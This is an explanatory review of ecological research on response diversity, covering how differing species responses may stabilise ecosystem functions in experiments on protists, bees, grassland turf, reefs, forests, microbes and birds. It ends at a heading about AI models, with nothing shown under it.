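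Respondents also differed on what the species are responding to. Some expected response diversity to concern a specific change, while others described it as an ability to cope with any change in conditions. Ross, Barros and colleagues propose keeping "response diversity" for a defined change and using "response capacity" for the open-ended ability. Several respondents worried about managers who add or remove species to increase response diversity without knowing which change is coming, because a mixture that suits drought may not suit fire or grazing.

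The value of a community's response diversity therefore depends on the function, the stressor and the range of conditions considered. For the three grazers, a complete statement would be that the divergence of their growth is 0.25 for a rise in temperature from 26 to 29 °C. That value would not hold for a rise to 31 °C, and it does not measure how the grazers respond to disease or fishing.

Survey respondents also disagreed about the relevant scale. For a hypothetical plant community, the typical respondent chose a timescale of about a year and a regional area, but answers varied widely and few respondents were very confident in theirs. Respondents ranked the complexity of species interactions among the greatest challenges, along with unclear definitions and multiple stressors.

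Half of those who commented on standard methods favoured them, but many doubted that a single method could suit every ecosystem and purpose. Ross, Barros and colleagues recommend a set of standard methods, one for each type of data, within a shared classification of concepts. Researchers could then compare studies that use the same type of data, such as growth curves or traits. This would not show whether a high value on one measure corresponds to a high value on another.

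## Experiments and field tests of whether response diversity stabilises ecosystems

Response diversity is worth measuring if communities with more of it keep functioning better when conditions change. To test this, researchers would ideally measure how each species responds, assemble communities from those species, and then change the conditions. In *Testing a biological mechanism of the insurance hypothesis in experimental aquatic communities*, Leary and Petchey (2009) did this with four protist species in laboratory microcosms, small containers that each hold a simple community. Earlier experiments on the insurance idea had not directly examined differences in how species respond.

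Leary and Petchey grew each species alone and recorded how temperature changed its growth rate and carrying capacity. They then put the species together in pairs and let the temperature fluctuate. Every community had two species, so differences in species number could not explain why some had a steadier total biomass. Because they had measured the responses in isolation, they did not have to infer them from the biomass records they used to judge stability.

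Total biomass varied less in pairs whose carrying capacities responded to temperature in more opposite ways. One population tended to fall when the other rose, which steadied the total, as the variance formula predicts.

Differences in growth rate had no such effect. A plausible reason is that growth rate determines only how fast a population approaches its carrying capacity, and protists multiply so quickly that they may spend most of their time near it. An index of response diversity based on growth rates would have missed the effect in this experiment.

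The findings also changed when Leary and Petchey left out the communities that contained one particular species. Four species can form only six pairs, and each species belongs to three of them, so leaving out one species can remove half the combinations. The experiment is good evidence that differing responses can steady a community, but it tested only two species at a time, in a closed container, with one variable changing.

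### Wild bees on farms

Pollination suits a field test because researchers can measure how much each species contributes. In 2009, Rachael Winfree and Claire Kremen searched two datasets for three mechanisms that could stabilise crop pollination by wild native bees. They found response diversity, and they also found that some species responded to the same pressure at different spatial scales. For example, one bee might depend on the fields next to its nest and another on the wider landscape. They did not find density compensation, in which some species become more numerous as others decline, although small experiments and models had suggested that it would occur.

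Species that fluctuate independently also steady the total, so the lack of density compensation does not rule out insurance. But Winfree and Kremen were looking for mechanisms that could stabilise pollination, and finding one does not show that it made pollination steadier.

For *Response diversity as a mechanism for stabilizing pollinator communities and pollination function*, Cariveau and Winfree (2011) netted 2,995 bees of 50 species on cranberry flowers at 16 farms over two years. They also offered unvisited flowers to individual bees and counted the pollen grains each bee left in a single visit. They estimated a species' contribution to pollination at a farm by multiplying its abundance there by its average number of grains per visit.

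Only nine species, which made up 94% of the bees, were common enough to analyse. Seven became scarcer as farmland covered more of the surrounding area, and two became more common. The species differed even more in their contributions to pollination than in their abundance. The bumblebee *Bombus impatiens* left the most pollen per visit and became more common as farmland increased, whereas the species that left the least pollen declined most steeply. Díaz and colleagues looked for the opposite, dangerous pattern, in which the species that contribute most to an ecosystem function are the most vulnerable.

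This study tested for response diversity by checking whether the relationship between abundance and farmland differed among species. A community can pass that test and still lose much of its pollination, because the relationship also differs when every species declines but at different rates.

*Response diversity to land use occurs but does not consistently stabilise ecosystem services* (Cariveau, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared farms along land-use gradients in three crop systems to test whether differences in how bee species respond to land use kept pollination steady. Bee species differed in their responses to farmland in all three systems, and their contributions to pollination also responded differently in two. Yet the study found no evidence that response diversity generally stabilised pollination.

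They suggested that response diversity might not be the main stabilising mechanism for these bees, or that the available measures might not capture the part of it that stabilises pollination. The second explanation is credible, because measures of divergence and balance, which account for whether gains offset losses, appeared only ten years or more later. Stability in this study also meant similar pollination across farms with different surroundings, whereas the theory of insurance is closer to describing similar pollination at one farm from year to year.

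A later analysis of blueberry farms found that response diversity did stabilise pollination. *Dominant species stabilize pollination services through response diversity, but not cross-scale redundancy* (2024) used bees netted at 16 commercial farms in southern New Jersey in 2011 and 2012. The researchers had chosen farms where the share of farmland within 300 metres was unrelated to the share within 1,500 metres, to separate responses at different scales. They then simulated communities with different sets of bee species and recorded the response diversity, number of species and stability of pollination in each.

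Pollination was more stable where response diversity was higher, but the effect came from a single species, *Andrena bradleyi*. This bee specialises on blueberry and, unlike the others, was very abundant at farms surrounded by intensive blueberry growing. The researchers therefore attributed the stability to that species' identity more than to the number of species. This is still response diversity by the 2003 definition, since the bee kept up a shared function where others declined. But the insurance is fragile, because a disease of *A. bradleyi* would remove it. Adding any other species with an unusual response would not give a grower the same benefit.

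*High diversity stabilizes the thermal resilience of pollinator communities in intensively managed grasslands* (Kühsel and Blüthgen, 2015) reports the temperatures at which 511 species of fly, bee, beetle and butterfly were active in 40 grasslands. Species in heavily used grasslands tolerated wider ranges of temperature, and their preferred temperatures complemented one another more. These communities were therefore projected to be more resilient to temperature, mainly because abundant flies that prefer cooler conditions made up for losses among other insects. Temperature explained 84% of the variation in pollinator activity across species and sites, which supports the projection, but nobody followed the communities through an unusually hot or cold period.

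Exotic species can also supply the positive responses. Along one gradient of farming intensity, they made up most of the pollinator species that increased, and they partly stabilised the total number of pollinators. Numbers within each functional group were rarely stable, however, so a count of all pollinators would have overestimated the insurance within any one group.

### Turf from 39 German meadows

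In *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, Manuel Pitzer and colleagues report an experiment in which they changed the conditions for turf from 39 grassland plots in three regions of Germany. The plots ranged from protected land with minimal use to intensively managed grassland. In 2020 the researchers cut a square metre of turf, 10 centimetres deep, from each plot, divided it into quarters and moved all 156 pieces to a botanical garden in Marburg.

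The researchers gave each quarter of a piece of turf a different treatment, mowing it once or twice a year with or without fertiliser. The two unfertilised treatments scored 0.99 and 1.4 on an index of land-use intensity, and the two fertilised ones scored 2.07 and 2.3. The average across the wider set of 150 plots was 1.79. Some plants therefore experienced more intensive land use than before and others less, depending on where they had come from.

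The team estimated response diversity from the field plots, using the abundance curves described in the previous section. Of the 96 species with usable curves, 47 became more abundant with more intensive land use, 39 became less abundant, and 10 did neither consistently. Perennial ryegrass (*Lolium perenne*) had the most positive response and quaking grass (*Briza media*) the most negative. The researchers calculated functional dispersion for each piece of turf from the differences between these responses. The values ranged from 0.01 to 0.42 before the treatments began, and turf from more intensively used land had lower values.

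To measure function, the team scanned the plants in late June 2020 and mid-August 2022 and calculated a greenness index from the light they reflected. The smaller the change in greenness, in either direction, the more stable they judged the turf to be. Greenness changed less in turf with higher response diversity. Past land use had no significant direct effect on stability, but it had a weak indirect effect because intensive use had lowered response diversity. Pitzer and colleagues give the p-value of this indirect effect as below 0.001, but the z-score they report, −2.599, corresponds to about 0.009, which would usually still count as significant.

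Turf with higher response diversity also tended to lose species without replacing them, whereas turf with low response diversity tended to swap one species for another. Pitzer and colleagues split the change in each piece's species list into a part due to loss and a part due to replacement, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the experiment's whole range of response diversity, the loss part rose by about 0.17 (0.409 per unit of response diversity) and the replacement part fell by about 0.21 (0.511 per unit).

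The insurance idea predicts these losses. If some species in a meadow do well under fertiliser and others do badly, the first group spreads and crowds out the second, so the meadow stays green with fewer species. A meadow where every species does badly declines until suitable species arrive from outside. The conclusion that response diversity makes species composition less stable is less secure than the finding about losses, because neither the total change in the species list nor a measure of change that took abundance into account was significantly related to response diversity. Response diversity mainly affected how the list changed. The clearest sign of instability was a larger fall in an index that combines the number of species with the evenness of their abundances.

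The measurement of function has a more serious weakness. The first scan was taken in June, before any of the treatments, and the second in August, after that summer's mowing. The change in greenness therefore includes normal seasonal change and regrowth after mowing, which could create a misleading link with response diversity if they differed between pieces of turf. Turf from intensively used land had lower response diversity and probably more fast-growing grasses, which may green up and recover from mowing on a different schedule. The analysis adjusted for past land use, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

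Two scans also cannot detect changes that reversed between them. Turf that turned brown in 2021 and recovered by the second scan would count as stable. Greenness levels off in dense vegetation, so the index detects losses of plant growth better than gains. Pitzer and colleagues reasonably argue that this hardly matters for a test of whether response diversity prevents losses.

Unlike Leary and Petchey, the team did not set the response diversity of the communities. The turf already had its own, along with its soil and the other effects of decades of mowing and grazing. The researchers also did not sort the plants into functional groups, so the result concerns the growth of the whole community. It does not show whether the species that did well filled the same role as those that did poorly in other respects, such as feeding insects.

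Over two years, response diversity fell where land use became more intensive and rose where it became less so. A meadow therefore uses up some of its insurance when species that do well under a change replace those that do poorly, and it has less left for the next change in the same direction.

### Heatwaves, floods and other pulses

Tests with pulse disturbances gave the least favourable results. Kunze and colleagues used both simulated communities and other researchers' experiments. They simulated 14,175 communities of ten competing species, each of which grew best at a different temperature. They let each community settle at 22 °C for 500 time steps, lowered the temperature to 15 °C for 50 steps, and then raised it again. For comparison, an identical community stayed at 22 °C throughout.

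The researchers varied three things: the average of the species' preferred temperatures, the spread of those temperatures, and the strength of competition. They measured instability by dividing the difference between a community's total biomass with and without the disturbance by the sum of the two, the same formula they used for each species' response. A value of −0.2 at a given time means that the disturbed community has two-thirds of the biomass it would otherwise have had. Adding up these values over time gives a single number that is zero for a perfectly stable community, negative if the pulse reduced biomass and positive if it increased it. This number reflects both how far biomass fell and how long it took to recover.

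Without competition, the communities with the highest response diversity were the most stable, as the insurance idea predicts. This relationship weakened as competition grew stronger. When the researchers calculated response diversity from each species' response in isolation, the most stable communities under stronger competition had intermediate diversity. When they calculated it from responses within the community, the relationship between divergence and stability gradually disappeared. The species' average response predicted stability in every case, but less precisely under stronger competition.

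The 134 experiments that Kunze and colleagues had assembled gave a similar result. They covered pulse disturbances such as pollution, drought, flooding and species removal, and each had an undisturbed control and at least three sampling dates. The species' average response predicted community stability (slope 0.97, standard error 0.27, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.44 to 1.50). Neither response dissimilarity nor response divergence was significantly related to stability.

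Kunze and colleagues attribute the difference from fluctuating environments to the direction of the temperature change. When temperature fluctuates, warm years favour some species and cool years favour others, so a community benefits from having both. A cold pulse shifts temperature in only one direction, so species that prefer warmth add to response diversity but are harmed most and lower the community's total. A community whose species all tolerate cold therefore does better.

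An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Two reefs each have three grazing species that contribute equally. On one reef the species prefer different temperatures, and on the other they all prefer the same temperature but tolerate extreme heat well. The table gives the percentage change in each species' grazing.

| Conditions | Varied reef | Total | Uniformly tough reef | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
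| Warm year | +20, 0, −20 | 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −10 |
| Cool year | −20, 0, +20 | 0 | +10, +10, +10 | +10 |
| Severe heatwave | −10, −50, −90 | −50 | −20, −20, −20 | −20 |

The varied reef is steadier from year to year, but it loses half its grazing in the heatwave, while the tough reef loses a fifth. Kunze and colleagues cite two studies of real communities that offer some support for this. In an experiment on marine phytoplankton, only the species that prefer high temperatures helped to sustain the community during a heatwave. In a long-term study of kelp forests, stability in marine heatwaves depended on which species were present and what they did, not just on how many there were.

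The direction of the pulse cannot fully explain the result, because high response diversity did go with stability in the simulated communities without competition, where the pulse also went in one direction. In those communities, a wide spread of preferred temperatures tended to produce both species that gained from the pulse and species that lost, so the average response was near zero. This made response diversity hard to distinguish from a balanced average, as Kunze and colleagues acknowledge.

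Competition changed how much biomass each species gained or lost. Cold-tolerant species that were strong competitors gained extra biomass when their rivals declined, while strong competitors that preferred warmth lost more than they would have lost alone. Two communities with the same spread of tolerances could therefore differ greatly in total biomass, depending on which species were the stronger competitors.

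The experiments also have limitations. Part of the link between the species' average response and the community's stability is simple arithmetic. The finding that variety did not predict stability is more informative, but the stability measure may have hidden part of the effect. It kept the sign of each deviation, so a community that gained biomass scored above zero and one that lost biomass scored below. Suppose two communities with no divergence score −0.6 and +0.6, and two with high divergence score −0.1 and +0.1. Both pairs average zero, and a straight line through the four points is flat, although the divergent communities stayed six times closer to normal. In the actual data, the largest deviations in both directions occurred where divergence was low. Analysing the size of the deviations, regardless of sign, would be a fairer test of the insurance idea.

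Each experiment also compared responses to a single disturbance, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence about insurance against a series of different disturbances. Managers who expect a cold spell one year and a flood the next need to know how the same community copes with both, because a community that is uniformly resistant to cold may be uniformly vulnerable to flooding.

### Forests after a hurricane and reefs after bleaching

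In 2011, Hurricane Jova struck tropical dry forest in western Mexico where researchers had been recording the trees for years. In *Response diversity and resilience to extreme events in tropical dry secondary forests*, Bhaskar, Arreola and colleagues compared how much standing biomass plots lost, and how fast it grew back, at different stages of regrowth after people had cleared them. They assessed response diversity by comparing how each species' leaf fall had varied with rainfall in the season when the forest turns from wet to dry, using data from the five years before the hurricane.

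Plots with higher response diversity recovered more slowly from the hurricane, a result the researchers called surprising. Kunze and colleagues, discussing the same study, add that these plots also resisted the hurricane better. Plots that resisted well generally recovered slowly, regardless of their response diversity.

A forest that regrows more slowly can still fare better after a disturbance. Suppose one forest loses 10 tonnes of wood per hectare and regrows 2 tonnes a year, while another loses 40 tonnes and regrows 6. The second regrows three times as fast, but it takes almost seven years to recover instead of five and has less wood throughout. Whether response diversity helped these forests therefore depends on the combined effect of resistance and recovery, which cannot be inferred from a correlation between response diversity and either one alone.

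The measure of response diversity is also questionable because it describes how trees react to rain, whereas a hurricane damages them mainly by wind. Species that react differently to a dry month may snap equally easily in a gale. Bhaskar and colleagues suspected that the forest was reacting to several disturbances at once, including past clearing and climate change. The plots also differed in age, which affects both the species present and how fast a forest grows.

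The best test so far on coral reefs tracked plant-eating fishes before and after a mass bleaching. In *Herbivore cross-scale redundancy supports response diversity and coral reef resilience*, Nash, Graham and colleagues used surveys of 21 reefs in the Seychelles from 1994, 2005 and 2011. Unusually warm water killed more than 90% of the live coral in 1998. Some reefs then began to recover, while others shifted towards seaweed.

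Garry Peterson and colleagues proposed in 1998 that species doing the same job at different spatial scales should respond differently to a disturbance. For instance, losing one patch of reef affects a large parrotfish less than a small one, because the large one feeds over a wider area. Nash and colleagues tested this idea using body size as a proxy for spatial scale. For each reef, they calculated how widely and evenly the weight of 37 fish species was spread across three functional groups and across five-centimetre size classes.

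Reefs with a wider and more even spread in 1994 recovered more between 2005 and 2011. The spread of functional groups alone predicted recovery less well than a measure that included body size. Changes in the fish populations may explain why. Small fish declined on all kinds of reef after the bleaching, probably because the dead coral collapsed and left them without shelter. On reefs with a moderate or wide spread of sizes, larger fish increased enough to make up for this decline, and may have benefited from the extra algae. Reefs with a narrow spread had few large fish to begin with, and larger fish made up for little of the decline there.

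The model explained 26% of the variation in recovery, so most of the difference between reefs had other causes. The reefs with a wide spread of fish sizes also had a greater total weight of plant-eating fish before and after the bleaching, so they had more spare capacity as well as more varied responses. A comparison of 21 reefs cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Nine of the reefs were in reserves that banned fishing, but allowing for this did not improve the model.

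The result is specific to a disturbance that harms small fish. Fishing mainly removes large fish, which also eat disproportionately more algae, so a wide spread of sizes might protect grazing less well against fishing than against bleaching. The protection also changed over time. A reef's spread of functional groups and sizes in 1994 did not predict its spread in 2005 or 2011, and many fish communities had not returned to their earlier composition, so a reef that survived one bleaching could be poorly prepared for another.

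Another reef study measured feeding directly, whereas the Seychelles surveys inferred it from the weight of fish. In Palau, researchers used unmanned video cameras to record how often fishes fed at 12 sites with different exposure to waves. According to the Leibniz Centre for Tropical Marine Research's *A diversity of fish species with different shapes and swimming skills* (2017), some species fed less in rough water, others fed just as much, and some fed more. Streamlined fishes seemed to cope better than those with bodies flattened from side to side. The comparison did not test whether grazing was steadier where the fishes were more varied. It does show that counting fish can overestimate grazing on a rough day, because a species can be present but feed less than usual.

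Differences among the corals may matter too. In 2014, Marissa Baskett, Nicholas Fabina and Kevin Gross published a model in which seaweed competes with a coral that withstands disturbance well, a coral that recovers quickly, or both. Having both corals could make the reef more resilient, because each took up space that seaweed would otherwise have occupied, which made it easier for the other to return when its larvae arrived from elsewhere. The benefit appeared only if the fast-recovering coral was not the stronger competitor and disturbances were severe enough that it would have collapsed without the other coral.

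The model suggests one way around the trade-off in the Mexican forests. A community can both resist a disturbance and recover from it quickly if some species resist and others recover, even if no single species can do both. As in the simulations of Kunze and colleagues, the outcome depends on which species competes most strongly. But the model has only two idealised corals, and fieldwork is needed to find out whether real reefs meet its conditions.

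### When the claim holds

The idea that response diversity stabilises ecosystems dates from 2003, but the evidence for it is thin. Mori and colleagues titled their 2013 review *Response diversity determines the resilience of ecosystems to environmental change*. Ross and Sasaki (2023) gave their review almost the same title, but began it with *Limited theoretical and empirical evidence that*. Kunze and colleagues point out that most work has been conceptual. They add that most field and laboratory studies have examined what changes response diversity, and far fewer have tested whether it changes stability. The Response Diversity Network's *Expert led priorities* (2026) describes the concept's uptake in empirical research and policy as slow.

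The evidence that response diversity has a stabilising effect is strongest where conditions fluctuate around an average, as in the protist experiment and the 40-year plankton record from Lake Geneva. National Taiwan University describes the analysis of that record as the first direct evidence that greater response diversity helps to stabilise the total biomass of a natural community. Observations from one lake cannot rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment can, but they cover many species living together in natural conditions, which the microcosms did not.

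Response diversity can protect a function under lasting environmental change if the community already contains species that benefit from the change and they have time to spread. The German turf met both conditions over two years. Forests would need much longer, because trees grow slowly. Response diversity cannot be relied on to preserve the existing species as well as the function, because the species that benefit may displace the others.

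In a pulse disturbance, variety helps only if it includes species that resist the pulse or recover from it quickly, and if those species contribute enough to the ecosystem function. The same is true to some extent of every kind of change. Blueberry pollination depended on one specialist bee and the Seychelles reefs on their large fish, so any estimate of the benefit of variety has to weight species by how much they contribute. *No general support for functional diversity enhancing resilience across terrestrial plant communities* reports a meta-analysis in which greater trait variety was not generally associated with faster or fuller recovery, and was associated with lower resilience in woody vegetation. Traits are only a proxy for responses, so this is not direct evidence against response diversity, but it is a reason not to treat every kind of variety as insurance.

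Competition makes prediction harder in all these cases, because a species' tolerance in isolation may not show whether it will gain or lose among competitors. Nearly all the tests also changed only one condition at a time. Pitzer and colleagues suggest that some species may tolerate most kinds of stress and others very few. If so, the first disturbance would leave a community of generally tough species, which might cope well with the next one despite its low response diversity. But if species that tolerate one stress tend to be less tolerant of another, the remaining community could be very vulnerable to the next disturbance.

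## How uniform conditions can leave redundancy without response diversity

A disturbance also determines which species are present when the next one occurs. Conditions that persist for years favour species that can perform a function under them, so the species that remain may have similar tolerances as well as similar functions. A functional group can then contain many species but have little response diversity.

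### How selection narrows a functional group

Suppose twelve species of bacteria break down the same pollutant in a river. Three of them grow best at pH 6, three at pH 7, three at pH 8 and three at pH 9, and none can grow at a pH more than half a unit from its optimum. The river's pH varies, so all twelve persist, with some dormant at any one time. A nearby treatment tank stays at pH 7. The nine species that need a different pH die out there, but wastewater brings in six more species that also grow best at pH 7.

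| | River | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Species present | 12 | 9 |
| Species active at pH 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Species active at pH 8 | 3 | 0 |

The tank normally has three times as many working species as the river, but none of its species work if a discharge raises the pH to 8.

Selection for one tolerance does not necessarily narrow the range of others. The nine species in the tank might still differ widely in how they react to heat, unless heat and pH tolerance tend to be correlated. Even if they are, the outcome is hard to predict. According to co-tolerance theory, if species that survive one stress also tend to survive another, the second stress should remove few additional species. Frishkoff (2018) found in simulations that this prediction can fail when some species benefit from an environmental change. Further changes could then either add to the loss of species or reduce it.

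Mori and colleagues argue that the rate at which a group loses response diversity as pressure increases matters more than how much it has at the start. For example, a group with ten kinds of response that loses two at each stage of intensification has none left after five stages, while a group that starts with four and loses one every two stages still has two. Managers who prioritize the group with the least response diversity today could therefore choose the wrong one.

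More intensive land use reduced response diversity in both the pooled plant data of Laliberté, Wells and colleagues and the German meadows in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*. But redundancy also fell in the pooled data. Researchers need a case in which redundancy stays high to show that uniform conditions can leave redundancy without response diversity.

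### Bacteria in streams and sewers

Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, looked for redundancy without response diversity in the Yanjin River basin in Guizhou, China. They sampled water at 26 sites in May 2023 and again in January 2024, for a total of 52 samples. Half came from streams and reservoirs, and the rest came from sewers, a municipal treatment plant and an industrial one.

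From DNA in the water, the team reconstructed 442 microbial genomes, which served as the species in the analysis. They compared the genomes on genes involved in the cycling of carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur. The similarity of two genomes is

similarity = (sum of the smaller gene counts)/(sum of the larger gene counts)

Suppose one bacterium has 2, 1 and 0 copies of three genes, and another has 1, 1 and 1. The smaller counts for each gene add up to 2 and the larger ones to 4, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Tang and colleagues kept only pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.246, a threshold they obtained by randomly shuffling the genes 1,000 times. An algorithm then sorted the bacteria in each sample into two to seven functional groups.

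The responses came from RNA, which cells produce when they use their genes. For each group, the team averaged the correlation in gene expression over all pairs of members and calculated

functional insurance index = mean similarity × (1 − mean correlation)

The second factor is their measure of response diversity. It is 0 if the members' expression matches perfectly, 1 if it is unrelated, and more than 1 if it tends to be opposite.

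The researchers called a group "robust" if its similarity was at least 0.30 and its response diversity was at least 0.50, and "fragile" if it met only the first condition.

| Type of group | Number | Mean similarity | Mean response diversity | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 86 | 0.343 | 0.712 | 0.244 |
| Fragile | 72 | 0.453 | 0.203 | 0.078 |

A further 76 groups had too little similarity to count as redundant. The two types differ in response diversity partly because a cut-off at 0.50 was used to separate them. Their difference in similarity is more informative, since both types only had to exceed 0.30. The bacteria that overlapped most in their genes also tended to have more similar gene expression.

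The index can flag backups that may fail together, but it leaves out how many there are. Two species and fifty species with the same average similarity and correlation get the same score. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance formula makes the two equivalent to 1.5 independent species and the fifty to 3.2. Multiplying the factors also hides which one is low. A group of close substitutes that respond alike, with a similarity of 0.8 and a response diversity of 0.2, has an index of 0.16. So does a group with a similarity of 0.2 and a response diversity of 0.8, whose species respond differently but are hardly substitutes at all.

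### More redundancy in sewers, more insurance in streams

Tang and colleagues measured each sample's total redundancy by multiplying the similarity of each pair of species by the abundance of the scarcer one, then adding up the results. The scarcer species limits the pair's redundancy because it would have to replace the more abundant one if that species disappeared.

| Source of water | Mean number of genomes | Total redundancy | Functional insurance index | Robust share of groups |
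|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 68 | 1.20 | 0.228 | 56% |
| Reservoirs | 63 | 0.88 | 0.206 | 55% |
| Sewers | 185 | 2.78 | 0.146 | 21% |
| Municipal plant | 120 | 1.99 | 0.147 | 31% |
| Industrial plant | 33 | 0.81 | 0.126 | 22% |

Sewers had the most redundancy but a much lower index than streams. The index averaged 57% higher in natural waters than in engineered ones (0.223 against 0.142). Response diversity accounts for nearly all of this difference, since it was 50% higher in natural waters (0.685 against 0.457).

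The abstract describes engineered systems in general as having the highest redundancy and the lowest insurance. That is true of the sewers and, to a lesser extent, the municipal plant. But the industrial plant had the lowest redundancy, so its bacteria lacked substitutes as well as varied responses.

The sewers' redundancy also came mainly from their number of species. If n equally common species are all equally similar, total redundancy is their pairwise similarity multiplied by (n − 1)/2, so it rises with every species added. After the researchers adjusted for the number of species, redundancy was about the same in every habitat, averaging 0.357. A typical pair of sewer bacteria was therefore about as interchangeable as a typical pair from a stream.

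### Whether the index measures insurance

Tang and colleagues inferred the responses from patterns of gene expression, without disturbing the communities to see which ones kept working. Their definition is unclear because it refers to the correlation between two species' expression levels within a sample, but a correlation needs several pairs of values, and one sample gives only one total per species. If the values are for individual genes, a high correlation means that two bacteria were using the same genes at the same time, but they might still react differently to a toxic discharge. Species that share more genes would also tend to have more similar expression, which could explain why the fragile groups had higher similarity.

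The link to ecosystem function is a correlation across sites. Samples with a higher index had less dissolved carbon dioxide and methane, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more complete carbon processing. Redundancy, adjusted for the number of species, was not related to either gas. According to the abstract, only the index had predictive power, but response diversity by itself was also significantly correlated with carbon dioxide.

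Sewage differs from stream water in many ways that could affect both the gases and the bacteria, including its organic matter content. Comparing sewers with each other, or streams with each other, would be more convincing. Low gas concentrations are also not necessarily stable, and two visits to each site provide little evidence about stability.

The researchers also found that the chemical make-up of dissolved organic matter varied more among low-index samples than among high-index ones. They took this as evidence that low insurance makes the chemistry less stable. But the low-index samples formed two clusters, one mostly from sewers and the other from treatment plants and stream sites downstream of a plant's outlet. When the researchers compared each cluster separately with the high-index samples, neither varied significantly more. Much of the extra variation may therefore come from combining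 two kinds of water.

The published counts and percentages are inconsistent, though this matters little. The counts for the three types of group add up to 234, the stated total, but their shares (35.4%, 29.6% and 31.3%) add up to only 96.3%. The shares fit a total of 243, which suggests either a misprint or nine unclassified groups.

The second inconsistency is more serious. Tang and colleagues divided the samples into high and low at a median index of 0.366, but the mean index across groups was 0.176. The index cannot be negative, so its median cannot be more than twice its mean. Averaging the index for each whole sample does not resolve the problem, because the mean of those averages was about 0.18, and a median of 0.366 would require half the samples to score almost zero. Until the authors explain the figure, it is unclear how they divided the samples to compare organic matter.

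Tang and colleagues propose that uniform conditions caused the low response diversity, but they also did not test this explanation or measure how much conditions varied over time at each site. The sewers contained the most species, which would be unexpected if harsh selection had removed most of them. The industrial plant fits the explanation better. It had few species, and response diversity fell from its inlet to its outlet, where it was lower than at any other site. The researchers attribute this to toxic substances and extreme conditions.

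### A treatment plant that recovered

Bacteria in engineered waters can still respond in varied ways. For *Integration of time-series meta-omics data reveals how microbial ecosystems respond to disturbance*, Herold, Martínez Arbas and colleagues (2020) sampled a municipal treatment plant weekly for 14 months. They followed 78 genomes and found that the bacteria varied widely in gene expression and in the substances they consumed. In autumn 2011, the supply of those substances changed markedly, and two previously less prominent kinds of bacteria surged. The community returned to its earlier state that winter. *Integrating multi-omics technologies to decipher microbiome functions*, a review that discusses the study, puts the recovery time at ten sludge-age cycles, each equal to the average time sludge stays in the plant.

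Herold and colleagues also disturbed sludge in laboratory reactors by adding oleic acid, a fatty acid, while oxygen levels changed. The bacteria responded within five hours. This is more direct evidence of how bacteria react than a correlation between expression patterns. But it comes from one plant, with no stream for comparison, and many of these bacteria can store or consume oleic acid, so a toxic discharge would be a harder test.

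Recovery of this kind may be common among microbes. *Time Series Genome-Centric Analysis Unveils Bacterial Response to Operational Disturbance* cites a survey of a few hundred studies, which found that microbial communities altered by pulse disturbances regained their function more often than their composition. Many treatment plants may therefore have useful substitute species, even if sewers have fewer of them than their species lists suggest, as the index of Tang and colleagues indicates.

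### Birds on Costa Rican farms

Bird surveys show why a functional group can have response diversity across a region but be unstable on farms there. In *Resilience and stability in bird guilds across tropical countryside*, Karp (2011) analysed 2,880 bird counts made over ten years in four regions of Costa Rica. The sites included 10 in native forest, 16 under low-intensity land use and 15 under high-intensity use.

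Karp's team divided the birds into functional groups, or guilds, based on diet. Mori and colleagues reproduce the results for birds that eat fruit, seeds, insects and nectar. Within each guild and region, species clustered by how their abundance differed among forest and the two kinds of farmland. Every guild had more than one cluster in every region, so all showed response diversity.

Intensive farming nevertheless made the communities less stable. Bird abundance, diversity, number of species and stability were on average 15% lower than in forest under low-intensity use and 50% lower under high-intensity use. The team found no evidence that some species became more numerous as others declined.

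These results are compatible because the clusters describe all the birds in a region. A fruit-eating species that thrives only in forest adds to its guild's response diversity, but it cannot replace a declining species on a plantation where it does not live. The birds on the plantation are those that tolerate intensive farming, and they may respond more alike than the guild as a whole.

Published comparisons do not establish that uniform conditions leave redundancy without response diversity. Having fewer species could explain much of the instability, even if response diversity did not change. If species fluctuate independently and equally, halving their number increases the relative fluctuation of the total by about 41%. Karp thought this averaging across species, known as the portfolio effect, probably explained why more diverse communities were steadier.

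### Whether the survivors are tougher

Selection could also make a community safer by removing its most sensitive species. *Land-use change undermines the stability of avian functional diversity* tested this possibility on 3,696 bird species in 1,281 communities around the world. In human-modified habitats, species with few substitutes were less likely to be the most sensitive, but the difference was significant only on farmland and in young regrowth.

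The researchers then simulated extinctions, removing the most sensitive species first, and tracked how quickly each community lost its variety of traits. Communities in farmland and cities lost it faster than those in undisturbed vegetation because they had fewer surplus species. The losses were greatest among birds that eat fruit or insects. Seed-eaters and birds with mixed diets held steady or became more resistant.

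The simulations measure how much variety a community loses when a given share of its species disappears. They do not estimate how many species a particular drought would kill, so they may underestimate how well communities of tough species would cope. A version in which tolerant species tended to last longer gave similar results, but it also measured the variety lost for a given share of species. The study is therefore good evidence that farmland birds have fewer substitutes, but weaker evidence that they would cope worse with the next disturbance. It also describes a loss of redundancy, whereas the sewers had plenty of species but apparently little variety in how those species responded.

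### When disturbance adds species

Some disturbances increase the number of species. In the bird study, light disturbance of natural vegetation raised redundancy and slightly increased the variety of the birds' traits, by 0.15 standard deviations.

Mori and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Mongolian grassland, where the number of plant species was highest at intermediate levels of grazing. Livestock eat the tasty grasses that would otherwise dominate, which leaves room for less competitive plants. But the variety of functional traits did not rise in proportion to the number of species, because many of the plants had similar traits. Plants in long-grazed dry rangelands may have independently evolved similar ways of resisting grazing.

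Moderate grazing can therefore add redundancy without adding much variety in function. The added plants might all withstand grazing but differ in how they cope with drought.

Newcomers can also restore what selection has removed. In the German turf experiment, for example, they replaced species lost from communities with low response diversity. Mori and colleagues suggest that newcomers can increase response diversity after a dominant species disappears. For this to happen, the dominant species must have been more sensitive to the change than its competitors, and suitable species must be able to reach the site.

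Uniform land use can leave fewer suitable new species nearby to colonise a site. Karp (2012) found that bird communities on low-intensity farms in Costa Rica differed from place to place about as much as those in forest, whereas intensive farming reduced these differences. A plantation surrounded by similar plantations can receive many birds from its neighbours, but most will belong to species it already has.

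## What would count as response diversity among AI models

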